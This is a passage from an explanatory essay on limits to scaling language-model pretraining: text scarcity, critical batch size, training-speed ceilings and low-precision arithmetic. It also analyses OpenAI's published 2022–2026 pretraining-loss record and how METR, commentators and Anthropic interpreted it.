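The forecast's weakest point is that it does not rule out ways around the limit. Villalobos and colleagues did not try to rule them out, and they expected developers to find one, because companies had spent far more on compute than on data and would shift their spending if text became scarce. They mentioned synthetic text, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from less data.

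The forecast has already prompted some of this work, as the warnings about thin gate oxides did. Muennighoff and colleagues cited the 2022 forecast as a reason to study repetition, and a year later Villalobos and colleagues used the results to raise their estimate of the stock of text and push back the date when it would run out.

Most of the known ways round the limit multiply the value of the stock by a fixed amount. If demand doubles every year, making the stock go four times as far delays the limit by two years, and Kim's factor of 5.17 delays it by about 2.4. The new gate insulator gave a similar one-time gain. A lasting solution would need a source of information that grows along with compute. Developers can produce as much rewritten text as they can pay for, but rewriting the same originals can only help a model learn more of what they already contain. Villalobos and colleagues suggest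 that models may eventually have to learn from conversations with users or from experiments in the real world, which could supply information that nobody has yet written down.

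## Limits on how fast a model can be trained

A developer with plenty of text and money still has to finish a training run within months, and adding chips shortens the run only up to a point. This limit comes partly from the stall in clock speeds. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for training language models, runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the last Pentium 4. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), it can still do 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about a million per clock cycle, and developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips. Since clock speeds stalled, extra compute has come mainly from doing more calculations at once, which helps only if the work can be divided.

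Training can only partly be done in parallel. In each step, the model predicts the tokens in one batch of text, and the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly. Thousands of chips can share the work on a batch, but work on the next batch can't start until the parameters have been adjusted.

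### Critical batch size

The simplest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch and take fewer steps. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) shows when this stops helping. The gradient computed from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes the step almost twice as useful. The benefit shrinks as the batch grows, and once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the work for almost no benefit.

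Over a whole run, this produces a trade-off between the number of steps, *K*, and the amount of data, *D*, needed to reach a given loss:

(*K*/*K*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*D*/*D*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

*K*ₘᵢₙ is the number of steps training would need with an unlimited batch size, and *D*ₘᵢₙ is the amount of data it would need with very small batches. The critical batch size is *D*ₘᵢₙ/*K*ₘᵢₙ.

| Batch size (critical = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Data (minimum = 1) |
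|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Training at ten times the critical batch size takes 45% fewer steps than training at the critical size, but needs 5.5 times as much data and compute. Adding chips cannot bring a run below *K*ₘᵢₙ steps.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise in the gradient predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. They also found that this critical batch size rises during training as the loss falls, because detecting a model's remaining errors takes more examples as the model improves.

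### How the critical batch size grows

Recent measurements suggest that the critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training text. If it grew as fast, the number of steps would stay the same and larger runs would be easy to speed up. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. The critical batch size hardly depended on model size when the amount of text was fixed. For a model with 302 million parameters, it grew as the amount of text to the power 0.47. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent using different text, another model design and another definition of the critical batch size.

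If the usable batch size grows as the square root of the amount of training text, 100 times as much text allows batches ten times as large but still requires ten times as many steps. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much text goes with 10,000 times the compute, so the number of steps grows slowly as compute increases.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. The team took copies of OLMo 1B and 7B saved at different points in training, trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. By enlarging the batch as the critical size grew, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer steps and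 a slightly lower loss. They could not tell whether the levelling-off was consistent with the square-root growth that the other teams had found.

The 2018 trade-off may also not describe current training methods well. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, constant for most of a run. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in this phase larger batches eventually need less data than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which the 2018 formula rules out. The most efficient batch size still rose as the loss fell.

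The optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into adjustments, also matters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained with a newer optimizer, Muon, reached a lower loss than one trained with the standard AdamW, even though the Muon run used batches twice as large. Batches have already become very large. *LIBRA* (2026) lists batch sizes of 16 million tokens for Llama 3 and up to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

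### The shortest possible step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these constraints to calculate the largest model that anyone could train in three months. A language model consists of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications on the way forward and another two, one after the other, on the way back to calculate the gradient. On NVIDIA's A100 chip they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, however small. They doubled this to allow for communication between chips. With 100 layers, a step therefore takes at least

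4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model would train on about 8.8 quadrillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 440 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ calculations, compared with about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

Current runs are far above this minimum. Training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes about a million steps. A three-month run with that many steps would spend almost 8 seconds on each, about 2,000 times the minimum.

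The ceiling is sensitive to its assumptions, because it is proportional to

(batch size × length of run / (number of layers × delay per multiplication))²

Doubling the batch size or the length of the run quadruples the ceiling. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

Efficiency falls well before the ceiling. When developers divide a calculation among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and must move more data per calculation. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so it sits idle unless it reuses each number many times. In the simulations, clusters of H100s fell below 80% of the efficiency of a single chip once training runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ calculations. A developer can still train a larger model by buying more chips, but each additional chip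 contributes less, until at the ceiling more chips contribute nothing.

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the largest run to date used about 10²⁶ calculations and that this number was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, a tenth of the efficiency threshold and a ten-thousandth of the ceiling. The largest runs would reach the threshold in 2028 and the ceiling in about 2033. The 2026 figure is projected from this trend because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, somewhat above the trend.

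Developers would run short of text at about the same time as they reached the efficiency threshold. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ calculations needs about 260 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion for all usable public text. A run at the ceiling would need about 30 times that stock. Money may run out even sooner, since a run of 10³⁰ calculations would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

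### Ways to raise the ceiling

Faster connections between chips would help only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could perhaps cut the delays tenfold without a completely new technology, which would raise the ceiling 100-fold. Greater bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange per second, would raise the efficiency threshold but not the ceiling. In their simulations, the threshold rose to 5 × 10³¹ calculations when they cut delays tenfold and linked all the chips with the fastest existing type of connection.

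Changes to training could raise the ceiling more. A model with fewer, wider layers needs fewer multiplications in sequence, although nobody had carefully measured how much this would reduce performance. A larger critical batch size would help even more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that critical batch size grows as training compute to the power 1/6. When they used a formula from the Chinese company DeepSeek with an exponent of 0.33, the ceiling rose to 3 × 10³⁶. A training run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

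The later measurements do not settle which assumption is right. Suppose models get deeper as they grow, following the rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from the Chinchilla team's models. If the critical batch size stays at Merrill's plateau of 17 million tokens, the ceiling is about 10³¹. If it keeps growing according to Zhang's formula, the ceiling is about 5 × 10³⁴, thousands of times higher. But reaching the higher ceiling requires batches of more than 4 billion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most about 25 billion tokens in total.

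### Repeated text needs smaller batches

Developers who run short of text can train on it several times, but this may tighten the limit on speed because repeated text may require smaller batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens and tuned the other settings separately for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was about 260,000 tokens, while formulas derived from training on new text gave batches three to five times as large. With the best batch, the loss was 2.977 and the model could make 20 useful passes over the text, compared with 3.124 and 8 passes for a batch eight times as large.

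The probable reason is that noise in the gradient makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. The noise is therefore useful when text is repeated, although it wastes effort on new text. But small batches require many steps, and Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its lowest loss.

That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no developer would wait that long. With a deadline, larger batches are better again, although they lead to a higher loss. Other changes to training can also reduce the need for noise. When Min combined the documents into new sequences on each pass and changed how the training treats the parameters that represent tokens, the best batch size doubled for the two smaller models.

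### Why loss falls quickly and then slowly

The limits so far concern the number of steps a developer can take. Each step also becomes less productive during training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters, along with OLMo 1B and 7B. On logarithmic axes, the loss of each model first falls along a steep line and then, after about 4,000 to 6,000 steps, along a much flatter one. They call this change loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step *K* is approximately

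*L* = *L*₀ × (*K*₀/*K*)^*r*

where *K*₀ and *L*₀ are the step and the loss at which the two lines meet, and *r* is the slope of the second line.

| Model | Loss where the lines meet | Slope afterwards, *r* | Fall in loss from doubling the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.3% |
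| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

Larger models generally reach a lower loss before their improvement slows, and they improve faster afterwards. For the six smaller models, most of the advantage in loss at the slowdown was already present after 32 steps.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples, which they call zero-sum learning. An adjustment that helps the model predict one token can make it worse at predicting another. If an adjustment lowers the loss on one token by 3 units and raises it on another by 2, the net gain is only 1 unit out of 5 units of total change, so 80% of the change has cancelled out. During the slowdown, the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95%, which cut progress tenfold. The average size of the changes also shrank, but this cut progress by only a factor of 1.5.

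They traced the cancellation to the gradients. After the slowdown, the gradients of different tokens point in almost opposite directions for most parameters. Larger models have more parameters for which the gradients still point the same way across tokens, which may explain their steeper slopes. The opposing gradients could also help explain why the critical batch size rises early in training, since detecting the small direction they share takes many examples.

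This mechanism explains a change of slope that every model goes through near the start of training, but it does not predict an end to the fall in loss. The loss keeps falling along the second line, and the theory gives no value at which the cancellation would become complete. Mircea and colleagues think a better training method might reduce the conflict without enlarging the model. If they are right, the conflict is closer to a removable inefficiency than to a limit like the thermal voltage.

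### Numbers with fewer bits

Chip makers have also increased compute by making each calculation less precise. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the space of one stored in 16, so a chip can move twice as many in the same time and usually do about twice as many calculations. But rounding adds errors, which could eventually cancel the gain.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They treated a model trained at lower precision as equivalent to one with fewer parameters. Their formula put the most efficient precision for training at about 7 to 8 bits. They expected training below 4 bits to require models so much larger that the savings would disappear. They also found that rounding a model's parameters after training does more damage the more text the model was trained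 on, and that beyond some point additional text makes the rounded model worse.

Later runs showed that low precision works at much larger scales. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits in 2024. In earlier tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from higher-precision training. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits. Its loss was up to about 1.5% higher than that of an 8-bit version, but its scores on standard tests were similar. NVIDIA kept some sensitive layers at higher precision and used several techniques to control rounding errors, so the result does not show that 4 bits are enough everywhere.

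Even if such methods keep improving, this source of compute is nearly exhausted. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and they can halve the number only twice more, to 2 and then 1. Using fewer bits also does little to reduce the minimum delay of each multiplication, which sets the ceiling on a three-month run.

### Limits on the curve and limits on the run

A cap on training steps can make loss level off even if the scaling law continues to hold. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the text term of the Chinchilla formula with separate terms for batch size, *M*, and number of steps, *K*:

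*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*M*^*b* + *C*/*K*^*c*

If a developer can't train a model for more than a certain number of steps, the last term stops shrinking. Larger models and larger batches can still reduce the other two terms, but the loss can't fall below *E* + *C*/*K*^*c*. Someone looking only at the largest runs could mistake this plateau for the irreducible loss. Fitting the formula is not yet a reliable way to distinguish the two, because on one of the two sets of runs that Schaipp used, the fitted value of *E* was close to zero.

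The entropy of text and the scaling exponents help define the curve, and extra money or time does not change them. Communication delays, the price of chips and the length of a run determine how far along the curve a developer can go. The critical batch size depends on the text and the optimizer, but it matters mainly because training time is limited. Low precision makes calculations cheaper but can raise the loss that a given model reaches.

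Developers could distinguish the two kinds of limit by training smaller models with the same method and text. If the smaller models still follow the formula and only the largest runs fall short of it, the cause is probably a constraint on those runs, such as too few steps. If the smaller models' results also start to level off with size, the curve itself has changed. The stall in clock speeds was the first kind of limit, since transistors kept getting faster.

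## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how fast loss was falling at the leading AI companies. On 22 November, OpenAI published its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Loss had barely changed for almost three years, then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki wanted companies to compare such figures and use them in shared safety standards, even though publishing them showed competitors how far OpenAI had progressed.

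The record covers 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested them all on the same snapshot of its internal code. Its researchers had long trusted this text because it could not have been in any model's training data. The GPT-4.5 team considered it their best test on unseen text, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes that quotes them. However, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

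The values in the table come from two secondhand accounts, DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The GPT-5.2 value is derived from the drop of 0.025 that DoNews reports between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
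| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 0.885 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 |

A model that divided its probability equally among 2.7 tokens would have a loss of 0.99, and one that divided it equally among 2.1 tokens would have a loss of 0.76. The newest model did not always have the lowest loss. GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher loss than GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from ten months earlier.

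Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows the entropy of this text, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The record shows only that this floor on the loss is no higher than about 0.76. He expected models to gain major new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but could not say which ones.

### Two lines through a dozen points

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The four adjustable numbers are the height of the first line, the slope of each line, and the date of the break. The fitting program searches for the values that bring the lines closest to the points.

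Cotra and colleagues' best fit, which leaves out an unreleased internal model, puts the break in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

The fit has four adjustable numbers, which is a lot for about a dozen points. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The estimate also depends on the starting point. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by only 0.025 over the next 33 months, or 0.009 a year. DoNews reports a fall of 0.110 from February to November 2026, which is 0.147 a year and 16 times as fast as in the flat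 stretch. A fit with a single break averages the early drop with the flat stretch. A fit with two breaks would show a steep fall, a long pause and another steep fall, which looks more like an earlier trend resuming than a new one starting.

METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Suppose the removable loss is 0.2 and steady growth in compute removes a fifth of what remains each year. Loss then falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.032 in the second and 0.026 in the third. To speed up the decline, a company has to increase its compute faster or improve its methods.

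### The wall of 2024 and 2025

Press reports in late 2024 described the leading companies as disappointed with their newest and largest models. Many of these reports mentioned scaling laws, but few distinguished between loss that fell less than the formulas predicted and loss that fell as predicted without making the models much more useful.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that November that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a conference the next month, he explained the levelling off by saying that compute was still growing but text was not, because there is only one internet. Epoch AI had been forecasting this shortage but did not expect it until about 2028.

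OpenAI's record supports the people who noticed a slowdown. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training stages and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The record fits Sutskever's mechanism much less well. The internet did not grow much in early 2026, yet loss fell more than four times as far in nine months as it had in the previous 33. Either a shortage of text had not been holding OpenAI back, or the company found a way around it. Nobody can score Sutskever's forecast, because he said only that pretraining as people knew it would end, without giving a date or a level of loss.

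Raschka (2026) disputes that pretraining had stopped improving. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, he takes the record as support for a view he had defended in 2025, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring next to newer methods. The evidence for 2025 is mixed, since GPT-4.5 made clear progress and GPT-5.2 reversed part of that gain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, who could see both the loss and the compute, still regarded loss on new text as predictable and did not report that the scaling law had failed.

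Seeing the early losses would not necessarily have helped outsiders predict the later ones. OpenAI loosely aimed to multiply compute by 100 with each whole version number, so half a version is about a tenfold increase. Loss fell by 0.08 over the first such step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by 0.034, or about 43% as much, over the second, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the reductions had kept shrinking at that rate, all the remaining steps together would have lowered loss by only 0.025. A forecaster in early 2025 could have calculated from this that loss would never go below 0.85, but OpenAI's models went below that level the following year. The compute figures here are based only on a naming convention, and OpenAI changed its training methods between models, but anyone who fits a floor to a company's successive models faces the same difficulties.

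### Why a chart of dates cannot test a scaling law

A scaling law relates loss to compute, while OpenAI's chart relates it to time. In the simplest form of the law,

*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*^*s*

where *C* is the training compute, *E* is the irreducible loss, and *k* and *s* are constants. For any series of losses above *E*, some series of values for *C* reproduces it exactly. The law could have held throughout the flat stretch if OpenAI was not using much more compute for its base models, and throughout 2026 if it suddenly used a great deal more.

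The increase would have to be very large. Over a short stretch of the curve, loss falls in proportion to the growth in the logarithm of compute, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm must grow seven times as fast. If compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, a year.

Better methods can supply part of this by letting a developer reach the same loss with less compute. The start-up Magic, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), reports matching a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about one-fiftieth of the calculations. Better selection of text has also saved a lot of compute. Such improvements change *k*, and perhaps *s*, so a company can move to a lower curve.

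It is hard to estimate from OpenAI's earlier models how much effective compute (compute multiplied by these savings) the 2026 models needed. For a nominal tenfold increase in compute, loss fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 4% from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 50 times the effective compute at the first rate and about 5,000 times at the second.

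Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether the steep fall came with much larger runs, but it would not separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. OpenAI could separate them by training small models with its 2023 methods and its 2026 methods on equal amounts of compute. The difference in loss would measure the contribution of research, and training models of several sizes with each set of methods would test the scaling law.

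### A delay followed by a catch-up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest account of 2026, which involves no new source of progress. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then solved the problem when it had a large stock of unused research and spare compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one much larger run. gw does not claim that this account is certainly true, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

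According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Brockman also called GPT-5.5 the result of a two-year research effort, so it was probably the same model. At GPT-5.5's release, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He was right, but he knew what OpenAI was training and gave no figures.

The timing of the steep fall complicates gw's account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's, so nearly all of the fall came after GPT-5.5, the model that was supposed to contain the two years of research. The research may have let OpenAI match its largest earlier model at a much lower cost, and larger runs may then have lowered the loss. OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm this.

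If the faster fall in loss is a catch-up, it should slow once the company has used up its spare compute and stored ideas. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fall should continue or become steeper as those systems improve. The two accounts predict different losses for 2027, and even a chart of loss by date could help to tell them apart if OpenAI's compute grew at a known pace.

### AI-assisted research

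Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 improvement to long-term research and investment in compute. According to DoNews, he credits automation with a smaller part, although AI contributed substantially to the design of the latest model. He thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

The timing supports his view that automation was not the main cause. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) examines figures that OpenAI released on its own research. OpenAI researchers' use of AI, measured in tokens, had risen by about 900% since July, but loss had started to fall faster in February. The number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. New training methods usually need to be confirmed by experiments, so a surge in AI-written code may not have produced a similar surge in discoveries.

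*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report with contrary evidence about Anthropic. The report found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. That speed-up came with reinforcement learning for reasoning models, in which a training program rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. Both arguments concern test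 scores, not loss, so they do little to explain why OpenAI's base models improved in 2026.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small, which makes each loss less certain. But because OpenAI tested every model on the same text, much of the sampling error should shift all the losses together without changing the differences between them.

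A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have a larger effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. GPT-4o used the newer o200k, whose vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens is roughly twice as large. OpenAI's *gpt oss* lists o4-mini among the other models that used o200k. A larger vocabulary usually divides a passage into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the passage equally well.

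Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company corrected for its change of tokenizer. If it did not, and o200k divides its code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-5.2's loss of 0.885 would equal 0.84 on the old scale. The loss would then have fallen by 0.07 over the flat stretch since GPT-4, instead of 0.025. The fall in 2026 would still be more than five times as fast, because the tokenizer changed two years earlier and so did not affect it.

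Ord has also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones. If so, the record could exaggerate how much they have improved at predicting text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their base models' loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. This weakens Ord's objection but does not rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted its training towards code in early 2026.

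It is also unlikely that OpenAI's loss fell so much because its internal code had slipped into its training data. The day after OpenAI's post, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same text. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their figures are comparable. Such a leak should have produced so large an improvement only in OpenAI's models, but MAI-2 also did far better than GPT-5.2.

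### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic also published a loss curve. It came from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose team fitted the scaling laws of 2020. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how high they are.

METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

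This is some of the best evidence on what caused the flat stretch. A general shortage of text, or a floor that all models were approaching, should have slowed both companies, while a failure to scale up at OpenAI would have slowed only OpenAI, which fits gw's account. Loss fell faster at both companies in 2026, which suggests that they also shared some cause, such as new chips, better methods or help from AI, though the change at Anthropic is too faint to say much about its size.

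Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to relying on loss alone to limit AI development, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers can also change their loss figures by altering the training data or the format of the test, and a limit on loss might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

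### Why test scores did not speed up in 2026

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sharp fall in loss should show up in their test scores. METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index, each of which combines many tests.

Capability had already risen without a matching fall in loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but oaoage lists their scores on a capability index as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

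On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a preliminary note. They think a model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts the next token and on how well it uses many tokens of output, for example by working through a problem step by step. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can improve on them without any change in loss. Longer and better reasoning could have produced most of the improvement in OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining could have produced more of it in 2026, while overall scores kept rising at about the same rate.

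Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits the part about reasoning. It finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI explains this slightly differently, suggesting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with such tight limits.

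Ivanov's data allow a rough split between the two strengths. Among the open models he studied, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Improvements outside pretraining therefore account for about half of the progress, and lower loss for most of the rest. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, their scores should have risen faster in 2026 as loss fell steeply, unless the other improvements slowed. METR's explanation therefore holds only if OpenAI's gains from better reasoning slowed at about the time its loss began to fall faster.
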